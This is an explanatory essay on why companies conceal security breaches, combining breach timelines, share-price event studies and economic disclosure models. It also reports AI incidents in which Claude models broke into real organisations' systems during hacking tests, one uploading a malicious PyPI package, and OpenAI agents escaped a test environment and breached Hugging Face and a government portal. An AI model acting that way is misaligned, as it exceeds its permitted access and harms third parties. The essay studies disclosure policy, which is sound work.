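# Why companies conceal security breaches, and how disclosure rules for AI incidents could counter it

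## Security breaches, AI incidents and who needs to be told

A security breach is unauthorised access to a company's systems or data, whether or not the intruder takes anything. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or in which someone compromises the systems or models of an AI developer (a company that trains advanced general-purpose AI models). In both cases, the company involved often knows before its customers, its shareholders or any public authority, and for a while it alone decides whom to tell. It may have good reasons to stay silent briefly, but it may also have a financial motive to stay silent for longer, because the news can bring lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price. Reporting rules are meant to outweigh that motive. AI developers now face the same choice about whom to tell, sometimes about events that no one outside the company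 can see.

### The dates in an incident

An incident has several dates: when it occurs, when someone inside the company notices something odd, when the company investigates and confirms what happened, and when it tells the victims, a regulator and the public. The order in which it tells them varies from case to case.

The 2025 breach at Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer, shows how far apart these dates can be. A former engineer had stolen a signing key, a secret code that can be used to forge login passes. The engineer had access to customer accounts from 14 April to 8 November, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *The Coupang Data Breach* (2026). Nobody at the company noticed during that time. The first warning came from a customer who wrote in about a suspicious email on 16 November, Digital Today (2026) reported. Coupang's staff told its security chief at 4 p.m. the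 next day, but the company didn't tell the authorities until 9:35 p.m. on 19 November, according to Reuters' *South Korea blames Coupang data breach on management failure, not sophisticated attack* (2026). That was more than 53 hours later, well past the 24-hour limit in Korean law. The public learned of the breach on 29 November, and Coupang's New York-listed American parent company made its first formal filing about it on 16 December.

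| From | To | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Access begins (14 April) | Security chief knows (17 November) | 217 days |
| Security chief knows | Authorities know (19 November) | about 53.5 hours |
| Security chief knows | Public knows (29 November) | 12 days |
| Security chief knows | Formal filing for US investors (16 December) | 29 days |
| Access begins | Public knows | 229 days |

Any of these intervals could be called the "delay", so a critic who complains of seven and a half months and a company that cites two days may both be describing the same breach accurately. The first row measures how well a company watches its systems. Withholding means knowing about an incident and not telling outsiders, so it can only begin once somebody inside knows, and only the rows that start on 17 November are relevant to it.

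The first interval is often long even when nobody is hiding anything. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers breaches the Google-owned security firm investigated in 2025, puts the median time between intrusion and detection at 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage cases. Both figures leave out breaches that nobody found, so the true intervals are presumably longer.

The dates a company reports can also change. Coupang at first said that the intrusion began on 24 June and that it became aware of it on 18 November, according to SecurityWeek's *Personal Information of 33.7 Million Stolen From Coupang* (2025). Government investigators later put the start in April and the moment of awareness on 17 November. A one-day difference matters little to customers, but it can determine whether a company met a 24-hour limit. The date of confirmation is especially open to dispute. European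 data protection law gives a company 72 hours to report a breach after becoming "aware" of it, which regulators interpret as being reasonably certain that it happened. The company can therefore investigate briefly before the 72 hours begin, but there may be disagreement about when that investigation should have ended.

AI incidents follow the same sequence, though a developer sometimes holds the evidence for months before it discovers the incident. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The earliest intrusions dated from April. Anthropic began to review its test records on 23 July, identified all three incidents on 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It published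 six days after discovering the incidents but more than three months after the first intrusion, and it already had the transcripts during that time. Fast disclosure after discovery is therefore weak evidence that a company had been looking hard for incidents.

### What each recipient needs

Victims need to know soon what the intruder saw and what they should do about it, but they don't need much more detail than that. Vimal (2025), in *South Korea’s Coupang apologises for data breach affecting 33.7m accounts*, reported that Coupang asked its customers to be wary of calls and messages impersonating the company. The engineer had also seen the entrance codes to some customers' apartment buildings. Residents can change a door code, but only if they know that a stranger has it, and a warning becomes less useful the longer it is delayed.

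Regulators need enough information to check what a company tells them. Coupang first reported a leak from 4,536 accounts, but inspectors from the Korea Internet & Security Agency went on site and found that it involved more than 30 million, according to Digital Today. The authorities can also order a company to preserve evidence, and did so here within an hour of Coupang's report. Coupang nonetheless left its automatic deletion running, which erased about five months of web access logs.

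A regulator that receives reports from many companies can also spot trends that a single victim could not see from its own case. For example, Mandiant found that fraudulent phone calls to staff had become the second most common way into the networks it investigated, while email fraud had fallen from 14% of cases to 6% in a year.

Investors need to know how much a breach will cost the company. Coupang told shareholders in its *Form 8-K/A* (2025), an amended notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that it would give customers vouchers worth about $1.2 billion and record them as a reduction in revenue. In June 2026, South Korea fined the company a record $409 million (Eom and Kang, 2026, *South Korea fines Coupang record $409 million for data breach*). An investor trying to price the shares would want estimates of sums like these far more than details about the signing key. The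 company's late report to the authorities would hardly have affected that investor's valuation, since the science ministry planned to fine it at most 30 million won, or about $20,600, for the delay. Under US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. A breach can therefore matter a great deal to the people whose data leaked without being material to shareholders.

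Other developers need to know the technical cause so that they can check their own systems for the same fault. By Anthropic's account, it started its July review because OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had announced two days earlier that its models had escaped from a test environment. Within about a day, the review found Anthropic's three incidents, intrusions that the company had missed for months. Anthropic urged other developers to run similar reviews. Helping other developers is probably the least familiar reason for disclosure, because laws on data breaches were developed with victims and investors in mind. It is also the hardest for a company to act on, since a useful technical account takes longer to write than a warning to change a password and reveals more.

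### Two kinds of AI incident

In one kind of AI incident, someone attacks the developer. The intruder may steal users' conversations, business records or model weights, which are the numbers produced by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. This is much like any other security breach, but theft of weights is harder to see from outside than theft of customer data, because the original weights stay in place and no customer finds a strange charge on a bank statement.

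In the other kind of incident, the developer's model causes the harm, for instance by harming a user's interests or entering a third party's systems. The victim is then someone other than the developer, and may not know whom to blame. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

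Hugging Face at least knew that it had an intruder. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations that Claude entered, and neither had noticed anything. In one of the tests, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. An outside party had therefore detected the package, but the explanation for it was in Anthropic's transcripts, which recorded the commands that Claude ran and the reasoning it wrote down.

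Searching such records is a large job even for the company that owns them. A later, wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, and one intrusion from January came to light only in August. No victim, journalist or regulator could have run that search without the developer's help.

In Mandiant's 2025 cases, which cover ordinary breaches, the breached company found the first evidence itself 52% of the time. An outside party alerted it in 34% of cases and the attacker did so in the remaining 14%. Nearly half of the discoveries therefore came from outside, but the company could still keep the news to itself. Attackers who announce themselves also tend to want something. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock up a company's files and demand payment, the attacker first alerted the company 44% of the time. A model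 trying to finish a test has no ransom to collect, so it lacks that reason to announce itself.

Outsiders can trace an incident more easily once they know where to look. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported that researchers had found OpenAI's agents hijacking user accounts at Hugging Face and probing the site for weaknesses as early as May 2026. But the report appeared in September, two months after the larger July breach became public, and by then everyone had a place to search and a likely culprit. It is therefore weak evidence that anyone would have connected the May activity to OpenAI without those leads.

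Whoever holds the evidence often also decides whether to share it. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US legal requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

### Lawful reasons to wait

Companies can sometimes justify withholding information. A good reason for waiting usually applies only to certain facts for a limited time, and the company can still disclose the rest. Withholding starts to become concealment when the company uses that reason to hold back other facts, or keeps using it after it no longer applies.

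The most common reason is that the investigation is unfinished. Investigators rely on logs, which many companies keep for only 90 days, while intruders using one piece of malware stayed inside networks for nearly 400 days (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Some of the devices these intruders favour have so little storage that they retain few traces of an attack. A company may therefore honestly not know what it has lost. If it discloses the breach immediately, it may be badly wrong, as Coupang was when it reported that 4,536 accounts were affected.

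Even so, uncertainty about the scale of a breach is a much better reason to report in stages than to say nothing. Hugging Face published its notice before it had finished assessing whether customer data was affected. It said so, and advised users to replace their access tokens (the codes that let software log in on a user's behalf). OpenAI, by contrast, completed its internal investigation before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a government statistics portal. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

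An unpatched flaw is a stronger reason for secrecy, because a full description of how an intruder got in can serve as instructions for the next one. Security researchers have worked out a compromise. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to produce a fix. If the fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details so that users can install it. Willis (2025), writing for the team, announced that Project Zero would also publicly name the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw to the maker, but withhold all technical details. The practice continues, and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* list includes a flaw in Apple's macOS reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

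These rules concern flaws, which may not have hurt anyone yet, so they don't transfer directly to breaches. But they suggest that the excuse justifies withholding only the technical details, which are the dangerous part. A company can tell a customer that someone has read their messages without explaining how. The excuse is also weaker when attackers already know about the flaw, and Google Project Zero then cuts the 90 days to seven.

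Finally, the police or another authority may ask a company to keep quiet while they pursue a suspect. In a statement attached to its *Form 8-K/A*, Coupang said the government had ordered it to keep confidential the operation to recover the former engineer's devices, including a laptop that divers pulled from a river. By Coupang's account, the order covered the recovery in December but not the breach, which the public had known about since November. Coupang's interim chief executive also testified that South Korea's National Intelligence Service had directed the company's internal investigation. The Korea Economic Institute records that the agency denied this and asked parliament to file a perjury complaint. Outsiders can check an official request afterwards only if it is in writing and states what it covers and when it ends.

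## How share prices respond when a breach is announced

Companies have a financial motive to withhold news of a breach only if announcing it costs them something. For a listed company, the easiest cost to measure is a fall in its share price. Researchers have measured this for more than twenty years, mostly with event studies, and most of the average falls they report are between 0.3% and about 2% in the days around the announcement. Thefts of personal data seem to cause larger falls than other breaches. Researchers disagree about how long the falls last.

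### How an event study works

Acquisti (2006), in *Data leaks hit share prices hard*, warned that checking only whether a company's share price fell after a breach can mislead, because market conditions may have caused the fall. An event study removes the market's effect on the price, and the change that remains is called the abnormal return.

The researcher first works out how the share normally moves with the market, by taking daily returns (percentage changes in price) from a period before the news and fitting a line to them:

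R = a + b × Rm

Here R is the share's return and Rm is the market's return on the same day. The number b measures how strongly the share follows the market, and a is the share's expected return when the market doesn't move. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) estimates a and b over 250 trading days, about a year, ending 50 days before the news so that the breach doesn't distort the estimate. The paper also allows for small companies' shares behaving differently from large ones', and cheap shares from expensive ones.

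For each day around the announcement, the researcher then subtracts the expected return from the actual one:

AR = R − (a + b × Rm)

Finally, the researcher adds up these daily figures, often for the day before the announcement, the day itself and the day after. The day before is included in case the news leaked, and the day after in case it came out once the market had closed.

Suppose that a is 0.02% and b is 1.2, and that the company announces its breach on a bad day for the market. With invented returns, the sum looks like this:

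| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +0.5% | +0.62% | +0.4% | −0.22% |
| Announcement | −1.0% | −1.18% | −2.5% | −1.32% |
| After | +0.8% | +0.98% | +0.6% | −0.38% |
| Total | +0.3% | +0.42% | −1.5% | −1.92% |

Nearly half of the drop on the announcement day came from a fall in the wider market. But over all three days the share should have risen slightly, so the abnormal loss is larger than the actual loss. For a company worth $10 billion, the abnormal loss is about $192 million.

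A single result like this proves little, because a poor sales report on the same day could have produced the same result. Researchers therefore average the results from many breaches and test whether the average is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so far from zero.

### How far prices fall

The first studies had few breaches to examine. Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) used newspaper reports of breaches at listed US companies and found limited evidence of an overall fall in share prices. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) found clearer evidence of a fall. Later researchers had more cases and could select them more strictly. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, studied only attacks in which outsiders obtained personal information. They confirmed the announcement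 dates by hand because they suspected that wrong dates had made earlier results less clear. Tosun (2021), in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, began with 267 attacks and kept the 58 that were deliberate, officially confirmed and not previously reported in the press.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali searched much more widely, using a database that tracks cyberattack news in more than 150,000 public sources. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues collected news headlines from the same years but applied stricter statistical tests. The table compares the results. Its figures for the two oldest studies come from summaries in *Investigating the Impact of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches on Organizational Performance* (2007) and *The Effect of Cyber-Attacks on Stock Returns* (Arcuri, Brogi and Gandolfi, 2018).

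| Study | Breaches measured | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | 43, from 1995–2000 | Clear fall only where intruders reached confidential data |
| Cavusoglu and colleagues | 66, from 1996–2001 | −2.1% within two days |
| Kamiya and colleagues | 165, from 2005–2017 | −0.84% over three days |
| Tosun | 58, from 2004–2019 | About −2% over three days |
| Maréchal and colleagues | 167, from 2012–2022 | −0.7% to −0.9% over three days, not significant after corrections |
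| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 776, from 2012–2022 | −0.30% over three days |

Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap between 0.3% and 2%. Three quarters of the events in the largest sample were attacks on companies that had been attacked before, and share prices barely moved after these. For a company's first attack, Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found a fall of 0.79%, close to Kamiya and colleagues' average.

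Maréchal and colleagues' estimate is also about that size, but they are less confident that it differs from zero. Companies that suffer breaches tend to resemble one another, so their shares move together, and the news itself makes prices more volatile. The usual tests ignore both problems, and once the researchers corrected for them, the average was no longer statistically significant. The other studies in the table all point towards a fall too, which is some reassurance, but their samples overlap, so they are not fully independent evidence. A small average fall seems likely, but its exact size is uncertain.

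### Which breaches cost most

The type of data matters more consistently than anything else. Kamiya and colleagues found a fall of 1.09% when attackers took financial information such as card or social security numbers, and an insignificant 0.23% when they took other personal data. The difference between the two averages was not significant over three days, but it was in most comparisons that controlled for company size, debt and other characteristics. Maréchal and colleagues found a fall of about 1.3% for data breaches and no significant effect for ransomware. They tested eleven types of incident, so one could have been significant by chance, but data breaches are the type we would expect from the earlier work. The exception is Arcuri and colleagues' study of 226 attacks from 1995 to 2015, which found the worst falls after attacks that did not expose confidential information, especially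 at financial companies.

Publicity also seems to deepen the fall. Share prices in Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's sample fell 0.41% over three days when national or international media covered the attack, and an insignificant 0.05% when only minor outlets did. Companies with above-average scores for protecting personal data lost about 1.5 percentage points more than others, perhaps because investors had expected better of them. If so, the companies with the best reputations for security would lose the most by announcing a breach.

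The evidence on repeated breaches is mixed. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that share prices fell more after a company's first attack than after later ones. Kamiya and colleagues, however, found an extra loss of about 2.5 points when a company suffered a second attack within a year, though this result is only weakly significant. Both could be true if investors grow used to occasional attacks but take two in quick succession as a sign of poor management.

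Kamiya and colleagues also checked whether investors punish companies for reporting late, and found no detectable effect. They had at most 67 attacks to study, too few to rule out a moderate penalty, but the result does not support the idea that investors punish delay.

### How long the fall lasts

Most of the reaction comes within a few days. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found a significant fall on the day of the announcement, which grew the next day and then shrank until it was no longer significant. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also found that the fall faded, averaging 0.39% over eleven days and 0.19% over twenty-one, neither of which was significant. In Kamiya and colleagues' sample, however, the fall was still about 1.1% over eleven days.

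The evidence on longer periods conflicts. Tosun compared breached companies with similar ones and found no significant difference in abnormal returns after one, three or five years. In *Discerning Cyber Risk*, Clare and Coggeshall (2026) followed 176 incidents that US companies reported between 2022 and 2024, each affecting at least 10,000 people. The companies' shares showed no loss after one trading day, but they were 2.6% behind the average share in the index after 101 trading days and 4.9% behind after 251.

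Neither result is strong. Tosun's one-year estimate is positive, but its margin of error is wide enough to include a substantial loss. Clare and Coggeshall compared companies with a simple index average, without adjusting for risk, and reported no significance tests. Their price data stops at the end of 2024, so almost none of that year's incidents can have contributed to the one-year figure. They also work for a group that sells cyber-risk scores, which gives it an interest in finding large losses. Many other things can happen to a company in a year, and event studies are much better at measuring a sudden drop than a slow decline.

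### Whether the fall is large enough to matter

An average loss of under 1%, which may disappear within weeks, seems a poor reason to risk a cover-up. Share prices often move by more than that. In Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's sample, three-day abnormal returns had a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of 3.8 percentage points, about thirteen times the average fall. An executive watching the share price might not be able to tell that the breach had affected it.

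Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali estimate an average loss of $309 million on the day of the news. They multiplied the average percentage fall by the companies' average value of $206 billion. But among widely reported attacks, shares in the smaller companies in their sample fell 0.79%, while shares in the larger ones fell only 0.06%. If the percentage falls are concentrated in smaller companies, the true average loss in dollars is probably lower.

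The better reply to the objection is that executives decide whether to announce a particular breach, not the average one. They know roughly what the intruder took, and can guess whether the reaction will be mild or severe. For data breaches, Maréchal and colleagues estimated a median loss of $105 million but a mean of $1.9 billion, so a few enormous losses dominate the total. Some of those reflect the size of the company more than the severity of the breach. But two months after Equifax, a credit reporting agency, announced its 2017 breach, its shares were down by almost a quarter, according to *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018). The spread of returns across all companies is weaker evidence, because it also reflects unrelated news. The largest three-day abnormal return in Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's sample was a gain of 32.8%,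 which the breach presumably didn't cause.

How much a company gains from silence also depends on why the price falls. A company has to pay for investigation and repairs even if it tells no one, but silence can prevent the loss of customers and trust, at least for a time. Kamiya and colleagues studied 75 attacks where the share price fell on the news, and found that identifiable costs, including legal penalties, made up only about 1% of the $104 billion lost in market value. This overstates the gap, because they chose cases where the price fell and had cost figures for only 21 of them. Among those 21, identifiable costs were about 6.5% of the loss. Tanimura and Wehrly, in *The Market Value and Reputational Effects from Lost Confidential Information*, found instead that companies that lose customer information suffer direct costs but, on average, no reputational penalty. If they are right,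 silence saves less than the fall in the share price suggests.

Executives may also care more about their own pay and jobs than about shareholders' losses. Kamiya and colleagues found that after attacks that exposed financial information, bonuses fell by 5 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay, though total pay did not change significantly. Tosun found no rise in dismissals, and chief executives' pay held steady at breached companies while it fell at similar ones. Equifax's chief executive resigned after the 2017 breach, but these averages suggest such cases are unusual. Neither study covers security chiefs, who often learn of a breach first and may have more reason to fear for their jobs.

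Lawsuits add costs that continue after the first few days. Target, an American retailer, lost about $890 million in market value on the day in 2013 when it announced the theft of customers' card details, and later reported $292 million in related expenses, including legal settlements. Shareholders can also sue. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, warns that if a share price stays low, they may challenge a company's earlier statements about the breach as inadequate or too optimistic. The threat of such lawsuits makes announcing a breach more expensive, but it also gives a company a reason not to play the breach down.

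### The breaches missing from the samples

A deeper problem with all these averages is that researchers can only measure the reaction to breaches that became public. Suppose that ten companies suffer breaches, and that announcing them would lower the share prices of eight by 0.5% each and the other two by 6% each. The true average fall is 1.6%. If the two with the most to lose stay silent, a researcher will see eight small falls and report an average of 0.5%. A stronger motive to conceal will therefore look weaker in the data. Companies also choose when to announce, and picking a busy news day may shrink the reaction further.

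Other gaps in the samples push the average the opposite way. *Do data breaches hurt the bottom line?*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that most breaches missing from the news are smaller or involve less valuable data. A sample built from news reports therefore leaves out many breaches that would hardly have moved the price. Nobody can tell from the announced cases alone which bias is larger. The method also requires a share price, so it can't be used for privately owned companies.

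In a column on Kamiya and colleagues' work, Insurance Journal (2018) pointed out that data on disclosed attacks is well suited to measuring the effect of disclosure, as opposed to the effect of the attack itself. An executive deciding whether to announce a breach would weigh the cost of disclosure.

Even a precise estimate of that cost would establish only that companies have a motive to conceal breaches. Tosun writes that companies are often reluctant to disclose breaches for fear of revealing sensitive information, and argues that share price movements around announcements help to "validate the fear of attacked firms". But those movements reflect only how investors reacted to the news. Researchers can't tell from them whether a company that announced late was afraid of that reaction or, like many breached companies, still trying to find out what it had lost. To show that companies acted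 on the motive, researchers need evidence about the decisions themselves, such as internal records of who knew what, or a comparison of withheld and announced breaches.

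## When concealing a breach pays

A fall in the share price gives a company a reason to hide a breach only if hiding it works. That depends on what investors conclude from silence and on how likely outsiders are to find out. Economists first argued, in the early 1980s, that hiding bad news should fail because investors will assume the worst about a company that says nothing. That argument holds only if investors know the company has news, and with a breach they usually don't. Concealment can then pay if the chance of discovery is low enough.

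### Why silence ought to fail

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may say nothing but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If a box held three apples, the seller would gain by saying it held at least three. A buyer who hears nothing should therefore conclude that the box is empty. Likewise, a seller who promises at least six apples must have exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. Sellers who understand this reveal the true number.

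Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but can't falsify it. The buyer adopts what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

The same reasoning applies to a company and its investors. Suppose a company could be worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and investors know that its manager knows the value. If all managers stayed silent, investors would pay the average, 50. Managers of companies worth more than 50 would then speak up to get a better price. The companies still silent would be worth 25 on average, so managers of those worth between 25 and 50 would speak up too. Investors would then pay only 12.5 for a silent company, and so on, until only a company worth 0 had nothing to gain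 by speaking. Economists call this process unravelling.

If unravelling worked for breaches, reporting rules would be largely unnecessary. Grossman concluded that a ban on lying is enough where disclosure is free, but he urged "extreme caution" because this fails when disclosure is costly. Milgrom identified another weak point, his proof's assumption that the buyer could check a salesman's claim to have reported everything. He suggested that others study the case where the buyer doesn't know how much data the salesman has.

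### When investors don't know whether there is news

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price but not the company's future earnings. One answer, which Jung and Kwon (1988) developed in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, is that investors may not know whether the manager has any information. A manager with no news can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can say nothing and look the same. Investors can't assume the worst of every silent company, because some have nothing to report.

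The result is a disclosure threshold: the manager announces values above it and hides values below it. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, derives the threshold for any spread of values, and the sum is simple when the values run evenly from 0 to 100. Let q be the probability that the manager has news, and T the threshold. A silent company belongs to one of two groups:

- The manager has no news. This has probability 1 − q, and these companies are worth 50 on average.
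- The manager is hiding a value below T. This has probability q × T/100, and these companies are worth T/2 on average.

Investors can't tell the groups apart, so they pay the weighted average:

P = [(1 − q) × 50 + q × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [(1 − q) + q × T/100]

A manager whose company is worth exactly T must do equally well by speaking or staying silent. Otherwise, managers just above or below T would change their minds and the threshold would move. So P = T, and substituting T for P gives:

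(1 − q) × T + q × T²/200 = (1 − q) × 50

When q is 0.5, this simplifies to T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0. The positive solution is T = −100 + √20,000, so the manager discloses only values above about 41. When q is 0.9, the equation becomes 0.1T + 0.0045T² = 5, and the threshold falls to about 24.

| Chance that the manager has news | Threshold, and price of a silent company | Share of silent companies hiding something |
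|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 5% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

As investors become surer that the manager knows something, the threshold approaches zero and unravelling returns. Until then, managers with bad news profit from silence. At q = 0.5, a manager whose company is worth 10 can sell shares at a price that values the company at 41. Companies with nothing to report bear the cost, because they are worth 50 on average but also sell at 41.

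### Why a silent company looks unbreached

Unlike the news in this example, a breach is always bad, and on most days most companies have none to report. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, applied Dye's model to this case. When a company is silent, investors should lower its share price by the probability that it is hiding an attack times the average damage from hidden attacks. But investors discover few attacks on their own, so they have little reason to suspect any particular company. The reduction is therefore small, which makes withholding attractive.

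Some invented figures show how attractive. Suppose there is a probability b that a company knows of a breach, and that announcing the breach would cost it anything from 0% to 10% of its value. Let m be the percentage by which investors mark down a silent company. The manager hides any breach that would cost more than m, so hidden breaches have a probability of b × (1 − m/10) and an average cost of (10 + m)/2. Setting m equal to the expected loss at a silent company, as before, gives:

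m − b × m²/20 = 5b

If b is 10%, the markdown m is about 0.5%, and the manager hides the 95% of breaches that would cost more than that. Even if b were 90%, m would be about 6.3% and the manager would hide 37% of breaches.

In this model, companies announce mild breaches and hide severe ones, and the losses that Amir and colleagues later measured fit that pattern. Legal duties and the fear of discovery probably explain more of the announcements of mild breaches than the model's own reason, which is that managers want to show investors they aren't hiding something worse. Few managers would risk lawsuits to correct a half-percent markdown by investors.

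Silence stops protecting a company once outsiders have a reason to suspect a breach. If customers' card details turn up for sale, investors know that there is news, and the company is in the same position as the apple seller. Jung and Kwon pointed out that a manager may have withheld information earlier if, after investors learn bad news from another source, the manager produces information to show that things are less bad than they feared. This sign is less reliable for breaches, because many companies first hear of a breach from the same outside sources.

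### When disclosure has its own costs

Verrecchia (1983) showed that managers may stay silent even when investors know they have news, provided that disclosure itself costs something. If the cost is c, the manager discloses only when the company's value minus c is at least the price of a silent company. The threshold therefore satisfies:

T − c = average of all values below T

If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average silent company is worth T/2, so T = 2c. If disclosure costs 5, companies worth less than 10 stay silent and investors value them at 5. A company worth 9 would have 4 left after paying to disclose, so it does better by staying silent and being valued at 5. Investors assume that silence means bad news, but they can't tell how bad.

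For a breach, the most obvious such cost is litigation. Amir and colleagues note that lawsuits follow almost every breach that becomes public, whether the company or someone else reveals it. A company that stays silent avoids them unless it is caught. Smith mentions the common criticism that the cost in Verrecchia's model is the same whatever the news. Lawsuits probably cost more after a severe breach, which would give companies another reason to hide the worst ones.

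The cost of disclosure can also change with time. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, suggests that if it falls, the threshold falls too, which could explain why companies delay some announcements. Disclosure costs a breached company less once engineers have fixed the flaw the intruder used, so a company that hid the breach in the first week may announce it in the sixth. An outsider who sees only the delay can't tell whether the company was waiting for the fix or hoping nobody would notice.

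### The concealment rule

Dye's 1985 model assumes that investors never discover what the manager withheld. In reality a hacker may boast, or a bank may trace stolen cards to one shop. To allow for this, let:

- L be the company's loss if it discloses the breach;
- D be its loss if it stays silent and outsiders discover the breach;
- F be the fine for concealment;
- p be the chance of discovery.

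Disclosure costs L for certain. Concealment costs D + F with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is p × (D + F). Concealment pays when:

p × (D + F) < L

Dividing both sides by D + F gives the break-even chance of discovery, L/(D + F). L and D exclude repairs and other costs the company must pay either way.

A hypothetical company worth $100 billion would lose $1 billion if it announced a breach. It would lose $4 billion if outsiders exposed the breach, because customers and investors would also react to the cover-up. Assuming there is no fine, concealment pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 25%. At a 10% chance, concealment has an expected cost of $400 million, less than the $1 billion cost of disclosure. At 40%, its expected cost rises to $1.6 billion, so the company does better to announce the breach.

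The severity of the breach matters only if it changes the ratio of L to D + F. If discovery always cost four times as much as disclosure, the break-even chance would be 25% for any breach. But the extra punishment for a cover-up may not grow with the breach. Suppose that it is always $3 billion:

| Loss if disclosed | Loss if discovered | Break-even chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | $3.1 billion | 3% |
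| $1 billion | $4 billion | 25% |
| $10 billion | $13 billion | 77% |

A company would then be foolish to hide a small breach unless discovery were very unlikely, but it might hide an enormous one even if discovery were more likely than not. Severe breaches tend to have more victims, though, so they may be harder to hide, which would reduce the incentive to conceal them.

Investors' suspicions lower the break-even chance of discovery. If investors have already taken $0.4 billion off the company's value in case it is hiding something, disclosure lowers that value by only another $0.6 billion and discovery by another $3.6 billion. The break-even chance is then about 17% instead of 25%.

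*Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) studies a closely related rule, under which a seller caught withholding information must pay the buyer damages equal to a multiple of the amount the buyer overpaid. If the multiple is four, a seller who gains $1 billion by staying silent risks paying $4 billion, so the damages deter withholding only if the chance of being caught is above 25%.

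Below that point, Dye found that higher damages can lead to less disclosure. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller, which makes silence more profitable. The result depends on how the model treats time and reputation. In *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes*, Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024) let news arrive at any moment between two compulsory reports, and found a range in which higher damages lead managers to stop hiding bad news and disclose everything. They also describe a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which managers disclose very bad news because withholding it harms their reputation. Dye's effect arises because the damages go to the buyers who set the price. A fine paid to the state wouldn't compensate those buyers, so it shouldn't have the same effect.

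Companies with a legal duty to report a breach can still weigh the costs and benefits of obeying it, as Dye (2013) assumes they do in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*. In the rule, the duty affects F. It also affects p if someone checks, and D if people think worse of a company that broke the law.

### Where the rule can mislead

The rule treats a loss today and a loss in several years as equal, but managers may not. Suppose the breach would come to light after two years and a manager discounts future losses at 20% a year. The $4 billion loss then counts as about $2.8 billion, and the break-even chance rises from 25% to 36%.

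A manager may also leave before anyone finds out. If outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering the breach each year, the chance of discovery is 19% within two years and 27% within three. Ignoring discounting, a chief executive who plans to leave after two years would therefore gain from concealing the breach, while a company that looked three years ahead would do better to disclose it.

Concealment also requires several people to keep a secret. Engineers find the breach, lawyers discuss it and executives approve the silence. If each person has a 2% chance of telling an outsider, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

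p = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

where n is the number of people who know. With five people it is about 10%, and with fifteen it is 26%, just over the break-even point in the example. Colleagues don't really act independently, since they may share a fear of losing their jobs or be angry about the same decision. But a company that wants to keep a breach secret has a reason to tell few of its own staff, which may also make the breach harder to investigate and repair.

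The intruder knows about the breach too, and the company cannot control what the intruder does. Amir and colleagues describe how hackers who stole 6.5 million encrypted passwords from LinkedIn, the professional networking site, published them hoping other hackers would help crack them. LinkedIn then acknowledged the breach. Managers can only guess at p, and one who underestimates it may conceal a breach when the rule favours disclosure.

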